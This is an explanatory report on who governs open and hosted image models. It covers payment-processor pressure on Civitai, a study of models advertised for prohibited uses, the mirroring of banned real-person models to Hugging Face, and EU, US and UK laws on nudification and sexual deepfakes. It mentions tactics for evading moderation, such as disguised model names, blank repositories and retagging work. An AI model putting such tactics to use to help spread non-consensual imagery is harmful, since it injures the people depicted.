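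Hassan wanted answers by August 20. Hugging Face does not appear to have published any, and it is unclear what it has changed on Spaces since the audit. Its handling of other complaints suggests that it removes individual items when people point them out. In July 2025, journalists sent it links to models for making sexual deepfakes, and it took down only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

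Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that Hugging Face was similarly inconsistent with language models. In October 2026, it removed a model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks but left up others from the same person that were advertised as unrestricted. It did not answer questions about why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and not others. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users uploaded models to Hugging Face after Civitai, which has stricter rules, had banned them.

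The European Commission said it was examining the audit's findings (Brandstätter, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, 2026). France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the Commission, the French police's reporting service and the country's media regulator (Loupia, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, 2026).

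Nvidia may soon have the final say over Hugging Face's rules. It announced in September that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion and keep it an open platform (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia said developers would not have to use its hardware, but that doesn't settle which tools Hugging Face will allow.

### One drawing by four routes

Suppose an art student wants a charcoal study of a nude adult in a standing pose. The model is imaginary, and the drawing is lawful where the student lives. The student could ask a chat product such as ChatGPT, use an app that an art school has built on a closed model's API (the connection through which other software sends it requests), visit a Space, or run an open-weight model at home. Different people make the decisions in each case:

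| Decision | Closed chat product | App built on a closed API | Hosted tool | Student's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model draws the picture | The company | The school, from the models on offer | The Space's maker | The student |
| What that model can draw | The company | The API company | The original developer and any fine-tuners | The same people, and the student through further fine-tuning |
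| Whether software rewrites the prompt | The company | The API company and the school | The Space's maker | The student |
| Whether a filter blocks the picture | The company | The API company; the school can add stricter filters | The Space's maker | The student |
| Whether the tool stays available | The company | The API company and the school | The Space's maker and Hugging Face | The student, who has the files |

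A student who asks ChatGPT for a nude life drawing will find the outcome hard to predict, because OpenAI's written rules don't ban nudity as such and its filters have to classify the drawing as sexual or not. Explaining that the picture is for a drawing class may help, because a language model screens the request. If ChatGPT still refuses, the student can't inspect or adjust the filter. The student can influence the default mainly by choosing which company to use. Midjourney's written rules forbid the drawing outright, while Google's allow for exceptions in art and education.

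If a school builds its app on Black Forest Labs' API, the company checks prompts, uploaded photographs and finished pictures. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* describes filters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) that developers cannot adjust or remove, and others, such as the one for gore, that they can adjust. A drawing of an imaginary person is not NCII, but the filter can't determine whether the person exists. If it mistakes the drawing for a picture of a real person, the school can't adjust the filter to correct the error.

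Black Forest Labs' *EU API Service Terms* require the school's rules for users to be at least as strict as the company's own. The school could ban nudes from the app, perhaps because some of its students are under 18, but it could not permit anything that Black Forest Labs forbids. The company's *Usage Policy* prohibits realistic images of a person's intimate parts made without that person's explicit consent. A charcoal drawing of nobody in particular would be unlikely to break that rule.

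Judging by the audit, the student will probably meet no filter on a Space, and the result will depend on the model its maker chose. If the maker kept Stable Diffusion's safety checker, the student may get a black image or an error message and can't lower the checker's threshold. They can try another Space, or copy this one if its code is public and delete the checker. Hugging Face has no obvious reason to object to the drawing under its rule on consent, but it might still take the Space down because of what other visitors do with it, and the student would then lose the tool too.

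At home, the student can choose a checkpoint and leave out the safety checker. A model whose developer removed most nudity from the training data may still draw bodies badly, in which case the student could switch to a checkpoint fine-tuned on figure drawings or add a LoRA for charcoal. None of the three developers' terms seems to forbid the picture, although the FLUX licence requires the student to review it before sharing it if no filter is running. Nobody else sees the request or the result, so Stability AI and Black Forest Labs could not tell if the student used a photograph of a classmate to make the same kind of drawing, which both forbid.

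## What happens when payment firms or hubs tighten the rules

The art student working at home still usually gets the model from a hub such as Civitai or Hugging Face. The hub can remove the model, and the firms that handle the hub's card payments can press it to do so.

### How a payment firm changes a site's rules

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard mostly deal with websites indirectly, by setting rules for the banks and payment processors that connect merchants to the network. These firms pass the rules on in their own contracts. A processor can also drop a site it considers too risky.

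A payment processor that objects to content on a site can threaten to stop handling the site's payments, even if no court or regulator has found the content illegal. The site then rewrites its content policy and removes whatever the new policy forbids. To users, this looks like any other policy change.

In July 2025, the games store Steam banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors or their card networks and banks, and many adult games disappeared. Valve, which runs Steam, said Mastercard had not contacted it directly, although one of Mastercard's rules led to the change. That rule forbids selling material that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value", along with anything else Mastercard finds unacceptable. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games to keep its payment contracts. Its processor, Stripe, said it would like to support adult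 material but that a banking partner had objected. A developer whose game was removed or hidden could therefore have trouble finding out which firm had made the decision.

### Civitai's rules before 2025

Civitai used to allow models that could produce non-consensual sexual images of real people, though it banned the images themselves, as 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* noted. The first company to force a change was OctoML, which supplied Civitai with computing power. In December 2023, after a 404 Media investigation, OctoML added a filter that stopped Civitai's users from generating sexually explicit images on its machines. It then ended the relationship, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Civitai began blocking nude images of certain celebrities and automatically altering requests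 with mature themes to keep children out of the pictures.

### Civitai loses its card payments

In January 2025, payment processors told Civitai to remove all NSFW content or lose the ability to take payments, according to a post Civitai (2025) published that October. Civitai says better moderation would not have satisfied them. It doesn't name the processors, and they have not given their side.

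In April, Civitai tried a smaller concession by banning depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and fetishes involving bodily excretions. It still allowed content showing real people, but made it harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the new rules to pressure from payment firms.

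Civitai still lost card payments after the concession. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), it said its processor was leaving because some payment firms treat AI image sites as high risk, especially if they allow mature content. The processor left on May 22, a day earlier than planned, and users could no longer use cards to buy memberships or Buzz, the site's currency for generating images.

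Users asked why Civitai didn't reverse the April rules, since the rules had failed. Civitai replied that payment processors specialising in riskier businesses had required the changes before starting talks, so reversing them would end those talks.

The talks soon led to a further ban. On May 22, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images depicting real people, including innocent ones. The ban covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford's face counts as a real likeness. Civitai cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but the payment firms set the deadline. Civitai had to finish the change that week to prepare for a new payment service.

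Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, 404 Media reported, using data from Wagner and Cetinic. The two researchers counted 33,804 such models in their own study of the site. New uploads or a different way of counting may explain the difference.

### Two versions of one site

The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 by September. In October, Civitai turned Civitai Green, which had been a filtered view of the main site, into a separate safe-for-work service that accepted cards through Stripe. On the main site, users could no longer generate NSFW images with the free Buzz they earned through activity. They could still use it to train LoRAs, including ones for sexual images, because Civitai classed LoRA training as safe-for-work whatever the subject.

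Civitai split its sites again in April 2026. It made civitai.com safe-for-work and moved mature content to civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page, says civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency.

Since November 2026, creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each of Civitai's two sites. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) explains that Civitai checks the civitai.com listing for mature content, but that both listings share the same files. For these models, the payment firms' standards now affect how Civitai presents them more than what they can generate.

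### Measuring models across eight hubs

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied what happens to models across hubs when some hubs have stricter rules than others. They looked for models whose makers openly advertised uses that hubs prohibit or restrict. Their data run from October 2022 to May 2026 and cover Civitai, CivArchive, LiblibAI, Hugging Face, ModelScope, SeaArt, Shakker and TensorArt.

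Two experts sorted the rules of seven hubs into ten categories. An eighth hub, CivArchive, publishes no rules. The researchers then searched all eight with 99 keywords based on the rules, such as "nudify" and "weapon", and found 42,906 candidate checkpoints and LoRAs. GPT-5 reviewed the titles, tags, descriptions and sample pictures. It identified 28,948 of the candidates as text-to-image models, and 23,947 of those as advertised for a prohibited or restricted use.

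The experts checked GPT-5's work by labelling 500 randomly chosen items at each stage. In the second stage, about 88 percent of the prohibited uses that GPT-5 assigned were correct, and it found about 94 percent of those the experts had identified. The total counts different versions of a model, and copies on different hubs, separately, so the number of distinct models is lower. But the search missed models whose makers avoided the obvious keywords. At least 66 of the models it found had disguised spellings in their names, such as "P_or_n".

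Wang and colleagues also generated pictures with 170 of these fine-tuned models and the 18 base models behind them. A vision-language model then scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched what their makers advertised, or 3.49 with their trigger words. The base models averaged 3.07 over all the prompts. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing the fine-tuned models would still leave people with base models that can produce a good deal of harmful material.

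#### What "harmful" means in the study

Wang and colleagues call all 23,947 models harmful, but they count a use as harmful if even one of the seven hubs prohibits or restricts it. The table shows the most common uses, and one model can appear in several rows.

| Advertised use | Models | Hubs with a rule against it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, camera angles or props | 17,499 | 3 |
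| Explicit body parts, fluids or fetishes | 9,623 | 4 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 9,065 | 7 |
| Sexual content in a realistic style | 5,934 | 3 |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 5 |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 | 4 |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 | 7 |

Civitai hosted the most models in the study, 10,678, but it had no rule against sexualised poses, the most common use. Many of those models therefore broke none of Civitai's rules. The total also includes models for lawful pictures of imaginary adults and for fan art of cartoon characters. It counts models that at least one hub doesn't want, so it doesn't show how many are illegal or hurt anyone.

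### CivArchive and the models that outlast a ban

CivArchive began as a way to preserve models that Civitai and other hubs had removed. Its pages describe models and link to copies on other sites, but it stores no model files itself.

CivArchive accounts for most of the copying in the study. Wang and colleagues report that hubs had mirrored 9,760 models from elsewhere, or 40.76 percent of the total. This includes all 8,318 CivArchive listings, since the site consists entirely of references to other hubs. Among the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 models, or 9 percent, were labeled as copies.

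In the study, 997 of CivArchive's listings, or 11.99 percent, led to models no longer on Civitai. Those models make up about 4 percent of all the models in the study. The study's summary says that 11.99 percent of the models remained accessible after bans on their original platforms, which is easy to misread as a share of all the models. Some may not have been banned, because creators can also take down their own work.

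The best evidence that stricter rules prompt copying comes from April 2025. Of the models in the study that appeared on any hub that month, 62 percent were on CivArchive, and 79 percent of those arrived on April 24, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. This single-day influx looks more like archivists copying files in bulk before Civitai could delete them than a migration, as Wang and colleagues call it. Creators did not leave Civitai. They added 451 such models there in April and 446 in May.

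Many of the copies are on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues followed CivArchive's links to 3,820 files in 942 Hugging Face repositories, uploaded by 424 accounts. About 80 percent of the repositories had no description or a blank one, so visitors and moderators couldn't easily tell what was in them. Hugging Face could find these files by following the same links, and it would have only a few hundred accounts to deal with.

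Four creators who opposed copying added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models. The phrases make unauthorised copies easier to find and may cause a strictly moderated site to delete those copies automatically.

### Models of real people reappear on Hugging Face

Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time to retrieve their models of real people before deleting them. Other users were already organising on Discord to save copies. In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, mostly of female celebrities.

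The uploaders had given the models names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them. But people who knew about a separate website could enter a model's name, its old Civitai link or its SHA256 hash (a string of characters that identifies an exact file) and get a link to the copy.

404 Media noted that Hugging Face's rules did not explicitly forbid models of real people. The company's consent rule covers only sexual content, and a LoRA of an actress's face isn't sexual in itself. Transformer found dozens of other models whose explicit file names made their purpose clearer, and one designed to make sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress had been online for almost five months.

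Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media. Its head of communications told Transformer that people should report such models, but did not say whether the company was looking for them itself. By July 24, Hugging Face had not banned the people who had uploaded the most, and many of their other models were still online.

### Does the pressure only move content elsewhere?

The copying supports the view that payment pressure only moves content between sites. Banned files survived, and a search engine helped people find them. Commercial services also spread the models. Of the models they studied, Wang and colleagues found 3,928 on Runware, a company that runs image models for other developers' software. An app built on Runware could offer one of these models to people who have never heard of Civitai.

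Creators can also earn money elsewhere. The largest commercial network in the study linked 668 models on three hubs, mainly through an online order form and a record of 914 completed commissions. Of the outside links in the models' descriptions, 43 percent led to sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi, where fans pay for memberships or individual items. These sites also rely on payment processors, so the same pressure could reach them.

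However, the copies are harder to find and use than the originals were on Civitai. 404 Media found copies of only about one in ten of the models that Civitai had deleted, although it may have missed some and users were still uploading more. Someone who wanted an image of a celebrity could once search for her name on Civitai and generate one there. Now they would have to know about the archive and probably install software to run the model.

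Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to seriously hamper the production of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily". TensorArt, an obvious alternative, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment firms. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that creators were running out of easy places to host such models.

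The bans probably reduced casual use, but nobody has measured by how much. The drop in Buzz buyers doesn't show the size of the effect, because people who wanted to make landscapes also couldn't pay by card. CivArchive's download figures don't show it either. Its listings average 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai, but it holds no files, so its figures probably include downloads from the original sites.

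A better test would track individual files. Because exact copies share a hash, the hubs could add up a banned model's downloads across every copy they host, then compare the total with downloads of similar models that stayed on Civitai. For example, if monthly downloads fell from 1,000 to 150 for a banned model and from 1,000 to 800 for a comparable permitted one, the ban would have reduced downloads by about 81 percent, relative to the 800 expected without it. If the banned model's downloads had fallen only to 780, the ban would have moved the file but barely reduced its downloads.

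Downloads would still be an imperfect measure, because one person can make thousands of pictures with one file. Researchers would also need to know how many pictures people generate on hosted services, and whether the people depicted find fewer pictures of themselves. Hugging Face, Civitai and Runware have much of the usage data, but outsiders can't reconstruct it from public pages.

Apple and Google can also remove "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, from their app stores. Removal stops new downloads from those stores and keeps the app from reaching people who would have found it by browsing. But if the model runs on the app maker's server, the maker can offer the same service through a website.

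### What lawful artists lose

Pressure from payment firms also affects people who don't use AI. In September 2026, artists on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists a subscription, found that the company had suspended some of their posts. The company told them it had acted "following a notice from our payment processor", according to *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (Amber V, 2026).

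Most of the suspended works were fiction with sexual or violent themes, and some were several years old. They fell under a policy separate from the company's list of banned content, which covers drawings and other non-realistic work that the company may ask an artist to revise. Works were often suspended for tags such as "hypnosis", "brainwashing" and "kidnapping". Civitai had banned hypnosis in April 2025, also under pressure from payment firms. The overlap between an American AI site and a Japanese art site suggests both were following similar standards from further up the payment chain.

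One artist lost a comic for "excessive violence". The artist said it showed no bloodshed or explicit gore, and suspected that the words "organs" and "corpse" in its description had triggered the removal. Another found that resubmitting a work with a new title or tags sometimes got it approved. If these accounts are right, the rule restricts how artists describe their work more than what they draw, and it most affects those who label disturbing material honestly.

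### The payment firms' reasons

Visa and Mastercard say they don't censor lawful content. When the Steam removals caused an outcry, Mastercard said it allows all lawful purchases but requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones, including sales of illegal adult content. Visa said it makes no moral judgements about legal purchases and asks for stronger safeguards where illegal activity is more likely.

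Payment firms have been criticised for doing too little as well as too much. In December 2020, a New York Times columnist writing about abuse videos on Pornhub called on card companies to stop working with the site, and Visa and Mastercard suspended payments within days. A processor earns only a small share of each sale and can't check whether the people in millions of pictures consented, so dropping a whole category is cheaper than examining individual cases.

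This reasoning is strongest for Civitai's models of real people, because neither the site nor the processor could easily tell whether an actress had agreed to one. Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might let it restore some of these models. The reasoning is much weaker for a drawn comic about hypnosis, which depicts no real person whose consent could be checked. Mastercard's statement about lawful purchases is also hard to reconcile with its own rule, which lets it reject any material it considers unacceptable, legal or not.

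## Which actor the law holds responsible

Payment firms can put pressure only on sites that need to take payments, but legislators can regulate any actor, and they have chosen different ones. The EU's new ban mainly applies to providers of image systems, while the removal duty in the United States applies to sites that publish pictures. British offences also cover individuals who make a picture.

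| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it requires or forbids | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on systems that make NCII or CSAM | Those who offer a system, and professional users | When someone offers or uses the system | Bans systems made for this material or lacking reasonable safeguards | Applies since December 2 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The developer, and anyone who modifies a model on a very large scale | When the model reaches the EU market | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | The Commission can impose fines since August 2, 2026 |
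| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms | On publication, or when a victim asks for removal | Removal within 48 hours | Removal duty applies since May 19, 2026 |
| UK offence of creating intimate images | The person who makes or requests the picture | On creation or request | Bans making sexual deepfakes of adults without consent | In force since February 2026 |
| UK offence on models made for CSAM | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies one | On possession | Bans the model itself | Part of the Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 |
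| US copyright law | Whoever copies a protected work, and sometimes those who help | In training or on output | Damages, and possibly a court order to block characters | Studios' suit against Midjourney appears undecided |
| China's rules for generative AI | Companies offering a service to the public in mainland China | Before launch and during operation | Bans politically forbidden content | In force since August 15, 2023 |

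### What the EU banned

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter CSAM. It also covers systems that produce, without explicit consent, realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity.

The Act calls whoever offers a system under their own name its provider. A provider breaks the ban if the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. A provider of a general image editor can also break it, if three things are true:

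- The forbidden material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
- Users can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system professionally, breaks the ban only by intentionally using the system to make such material, so generating a nude by accident is not a violation.

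The amendment's recitals, which guide interpretation but impose no duties, list safeguards that a provider may choose from, including data cleaning, refusal training, checks on prompts, output filters, abuse detection and a way to act on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. According to the recitals, a provider's ability to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, for example, as open source.

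The definition of intimate material is narrower than the public debate might suggest, because it excludes "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". An edit that puts a real woman in an ordinary bikini is therefore outside the ban. In January, X stopped Grok's account from making such edits, and The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) notes that Belgium's digital minister had backed the ban as the "Grok amendment". Removing a hijab is also outside the ban, as are nudes of people who don't exist, including the art student's charcoal study.

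A provider may still offer a system for making nude pictures of real people who consent to them. According to the recitals, the provider should then have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

### The ban applied to three cases

A closed service such as ChatGPT is the easiest case. OpenAI is the provider, and undressing a person in an uploaded photograph is an obvious misuse of an image editor, so whether OpenAI complies with the ban depends on its safeguards, which don't have to be perfect. In OpenAI's September tests, about 0.5 percent of prompts written to elicit sexual content from the Sunburst model produced a forbidden picture that the filters missed. That rate seems compatible with "sufficiently reduce", though a regulator would also want to know what happens when a user keeps rewording the request. A service that ignored reports of a way around its filters would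 be in a much weaker position than one that fixed the problem.

The maker of a Hugging Face Space is its most natural provider, because they chose the model and put the tool online. The AI Forensics audit found that seven of nine models behind popular image editors would undress a woman on a plain request. That comes close to what the ban describes, since the researchers modified nothing and the misuse was foreseeable. But a regulator would have to try more than one prompt to show that the outcome was reproducible. A hobbyist might also argue that a free Space isn't "made available on the market", because the Act's definition of that term requires a commercial activity. This argument may not help much, since the ban separately covers putting a system into service.

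The liability of the other two companies is less clear. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as an interface. A developer that publishes only weights can therefore argue that it has not offered a system. That argument is weaker if the release includes code that lets anyone type a prompt and get a picture. An open-source licence alone doesn't protect the developer, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices. Hugging Face can argue that it only hosts somebody else's system, but the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, still requires it to let people report illegal content and to deal with those reports.

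Suppose a man trains a LoRA on photographs of a colleague and generates nudes of her on his own computer. The AI Act's rules for deployers exclude purely personal, non-professional use, so the new ban doesn't apply to him. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only if the creator also makes them accessible to the public and serious harm is likely. If he shows nobody, his liability depends on national law. Sexual pictures of a child fall under criminal law on CSAM, which does apply to individuals.

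If he made the model available through a public web page, he could become a provider himself. It is less clear whether uploading only the LoRA would make him one, for the same reason that publishing bare weights is a less clear case. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief written before the ban applied, recommended extending the ban to the misuse of open-weight models.

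### Who enforces the ban

Who enforces the ban depends on who built the system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone enforces it when one company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Office is also responsible for systems integrated into the largest platforms and search engines. ChatGPT and Gemini seem to fall in the first category, and Grok's account on X in the second. An art school that builds an app on OpenAI's model answers to a national authority, as does the maker of a Space that runs someone else's model.

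National authorities are the weaker part of this arrangement. A week before the ban began, Green members of the European Parliament reported in a press release that Austria, Belgium and Croatia lacked a basis for enforcing it (Grüne, 2026). Austria had not named an authority, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. The Belgian government expects its telecommunications regulator to take the role, but parliament has not set a date for voting on the necessary law, according to The Brussels Times. In all, 81 members, including the Greens, asked the Commission to enforce the ban actively from the first day instead of waiting for complaints.

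On the first day of the ban, the European Commission sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudification apps from spreading (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). It also opened a complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises and published draft guidelines for comment until January 8, 2027. Providers therefore have to comply with a standard of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards before the Commission has issued final guidance on it.

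The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. A small nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. It might treat that as a business expense, so an order to shut it down would matter more.

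Finding the business may be the harder part. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that offers the first few pictures free to anyone with an email address. In September, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found search results linking 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Some of that content may have disappeared or never existed, but the researchers found manipulated images still online of eight members, all women.

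They also found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. Gateway pages don't generate anything, so the ban on AI systems may not cover them. The pages may break data protection law, but their operators are often anonymous or outside the EU. The DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, and most of these sites are small.

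Another duty took effect on December 2. According to Jarovsky, providers of generative systems that were on the EU market before August 2, 2026 must now mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The law therefore sets a default for every covered picture. Someone running an open-weight model can still leave out the marking step if that step is separate from the weights.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

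The AI Act also sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a text-to-image model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

Someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute:

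C_modification > C_original / 3

- C_modification is the number of operations used in the further training.
- C_original is the number used to train the original model.

For a model trained with 10²³ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²². PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines cite eight example models that took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. For the model at the top of that range, the threshold would be about 2.2 × 10²³.

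A LoRA run falls far below both figures. Suppose a home graphics card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and trains a LoRA for ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. The total is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table compares this with a much larger community project, using the 430 hours that Kohaku XL Zeta took and assuming eight such cards.

| Training run | Estimated operations | Share of the 3.3 × 10²² threshold |
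|---|---|---|
| LoRA, ten hours on one card | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.01% |
| Full fine-tune, 430 hours on eight cards | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.7% |

The hobbyist would have to train on that card for more than ten years to reach the threshold. The estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the result for the LoRA.

Some older base models may not count as general-purpose. Researchers estimated 150,000 processor hours for retraining Stable Diffusion 2.0. At the same assumed speed, that is 5.4 × 10²² operations, about half the Commission's figure. However, the figure is only an indication, and the guidelines are not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means.

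Even a fine-tuner who crossed the threshold would only have to document the modification, including the new training data, and not the whole model. Original developers, including open-source ones, have to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. Open-source developers are exempt from other paperwork only if their licence is genuinely free, so Qwen-Image would presumably qualify and the non-commercial FLUX models would not. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

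This rule does not exempt a fine-tuner from the ban on nudification systems, which has no compute threshold, so even a LoRA trained in ten hours can be the core of a banned system. But a fine-tuner who only makes every face look alike, or every woman look 24, has no duty under the modifier rule to tell anyone.

### The American removal duty

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, a person who knowingly publishes intimate images of an identifiable person without consent commits a federal crime. This includes AI-generated images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm.

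Since May 19, 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, must identify the image, give contact details and state in good faith that the person depicted did not consent to its publication. The platform must then make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty much as it does its rules against unfair business practices.

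The law does little to change what a model will draw. If a user posts a sexual deepfake on Civitai, the woman it shows can demand its removal, but she can't use the same procedure to remove the LoRA that produced it, because a LoRA is not a picture. The procedure also doesn't apply to a Hugging Face Space that returns the picture only to the person who requested it. Removal requests give a developer a reason to filter its model's output, particularly if its product also publishes the results, as Grok did on X.

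The 48-hour limit gives victims a fixed deadline for removal. Shultz and colleagues point out that neither the DSA nor the EU's data protection law sets one. But a short deadline also encourages platforms to remove images before checking them. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no formal right of appeal. An artist who draws a realistic nude of a consenting model could have the picture taken down because of a mistaken request.

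### British offences on pictures, tools and models

The law in England and Wales can hold the user responsible. Since February 2026, it has been an offence there to intentionally create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Creating one is an offence even if the maker never shares it. The EU's ban would not cover the man who generated nudes of his colleague at home, but he could be committing a crime if he did the same in London, though police would have to learn about it to enforce the law.

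In February 2025 the government introduced its Crime and Policing Bill, which included a second offence, on models made for CSAM. The bill made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted for creating sexual images of children. Its definition includes information in electronic form, which seems to cover a LoRA file. A prosecutor would not need to show that the owner had generated any images.

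A general model such as Stable Diffusion would not ordinarily qualify, even if somebody could misuse it, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. A file's purpose could be difficult to prove when the file is named "Test model" and its page is blank. The government also proposed letting authorised organisations test models for this ability, since a developer checking a safeguard would otherwise risk committing an offence.

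In December 2025 the government announced that it would also ban nudification tools, and during the Grok scandal it said it would do so through the same bill. The planned ban targeted people who create or supply tools designed to undress others. It was narrower than the EU's ban, which also covers general image editors with inadequate safeguards.

Shultz and colleagues describe a British duty to remove such images within 48 hours as newly enacted. The government had planned to include that duty in the same bill, which suggests the bill is now law. Some of its offences may not be in force yet, because ministers often bring acts into effect in stages.

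### Official proceedings over Grok

In Grok's case, the developer of the image generator and the platform that published the pictures belonged to the same group, but regulators still had to decide which company had broken which law. Four authorities have opened formal investigations connected with sexualised AI images such as Grok's, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

| Authority | Opened in 2026 | Company | Main question |
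|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | January 12 | X | Whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content |
| European Commission | January 26 | X | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform |
| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator | February 3 | X and xAI | Whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully |
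| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | February 17 | X | Whether X complied with EU data protection law |

Ofcom's investigation did not include xAI, although xAI had built the generator. Ofcom said in February that this was because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. The Act regulates services where users share content, so it clearly covers Grok's public replies on X, but it covers chatbots only in some circumstances. The data protection regulators could include the developer more easily, since editing a real woman's photograph uses her personal data whether or not anyone publishes the result.

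Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission can fine one up to 6 percent of its turnover under the DSA. But Paul Weiss mentions no outcome from any of the four investigations, and opening an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law.

Other authorities obtained results sooner. In January, California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. The most direct action came in March, when an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing undressed images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the company had not shown its safeguards worked.

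X changed Grok's permission default on January 14, two days after Ofcom opened its case and before the Commission opened its own. So the prospect of enforcement, among other pressures, may have influenced the default well before any regulator reached a decision.

### How a copyright suit could change what a model draws

Copyright holders can ask a court to award damages and to order a change in the product. Disney and Universal asked for both when they sued Midjourney in a federal court in California in June 2025. They accused it of copying their films to train its models and of producing recognisable pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. They pointed out that Midjourney already blocked violence and nudity, so it could presumably block their characters the same way.

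Midjourney replied that training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and that its users are responsible for how they use the pictures. Training and output are separate disputes. If Midjourney won on training and lost on output, it could keep its model but would need a filter for copyrighted characters. If it lost on training, a filter might not be enough, and it might have to retrain the model or buy a licence.

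A court order to block the characters would probably matter more than damages. The studios listed about 150 works, and the maximum for each wilfully infringed work is $150,000, so damages could reach about $22.5 million. The studios put Midjourney's 2024 revenue at $300 million, so the company could pay the damages and carry on, but it would have to comply with an order.

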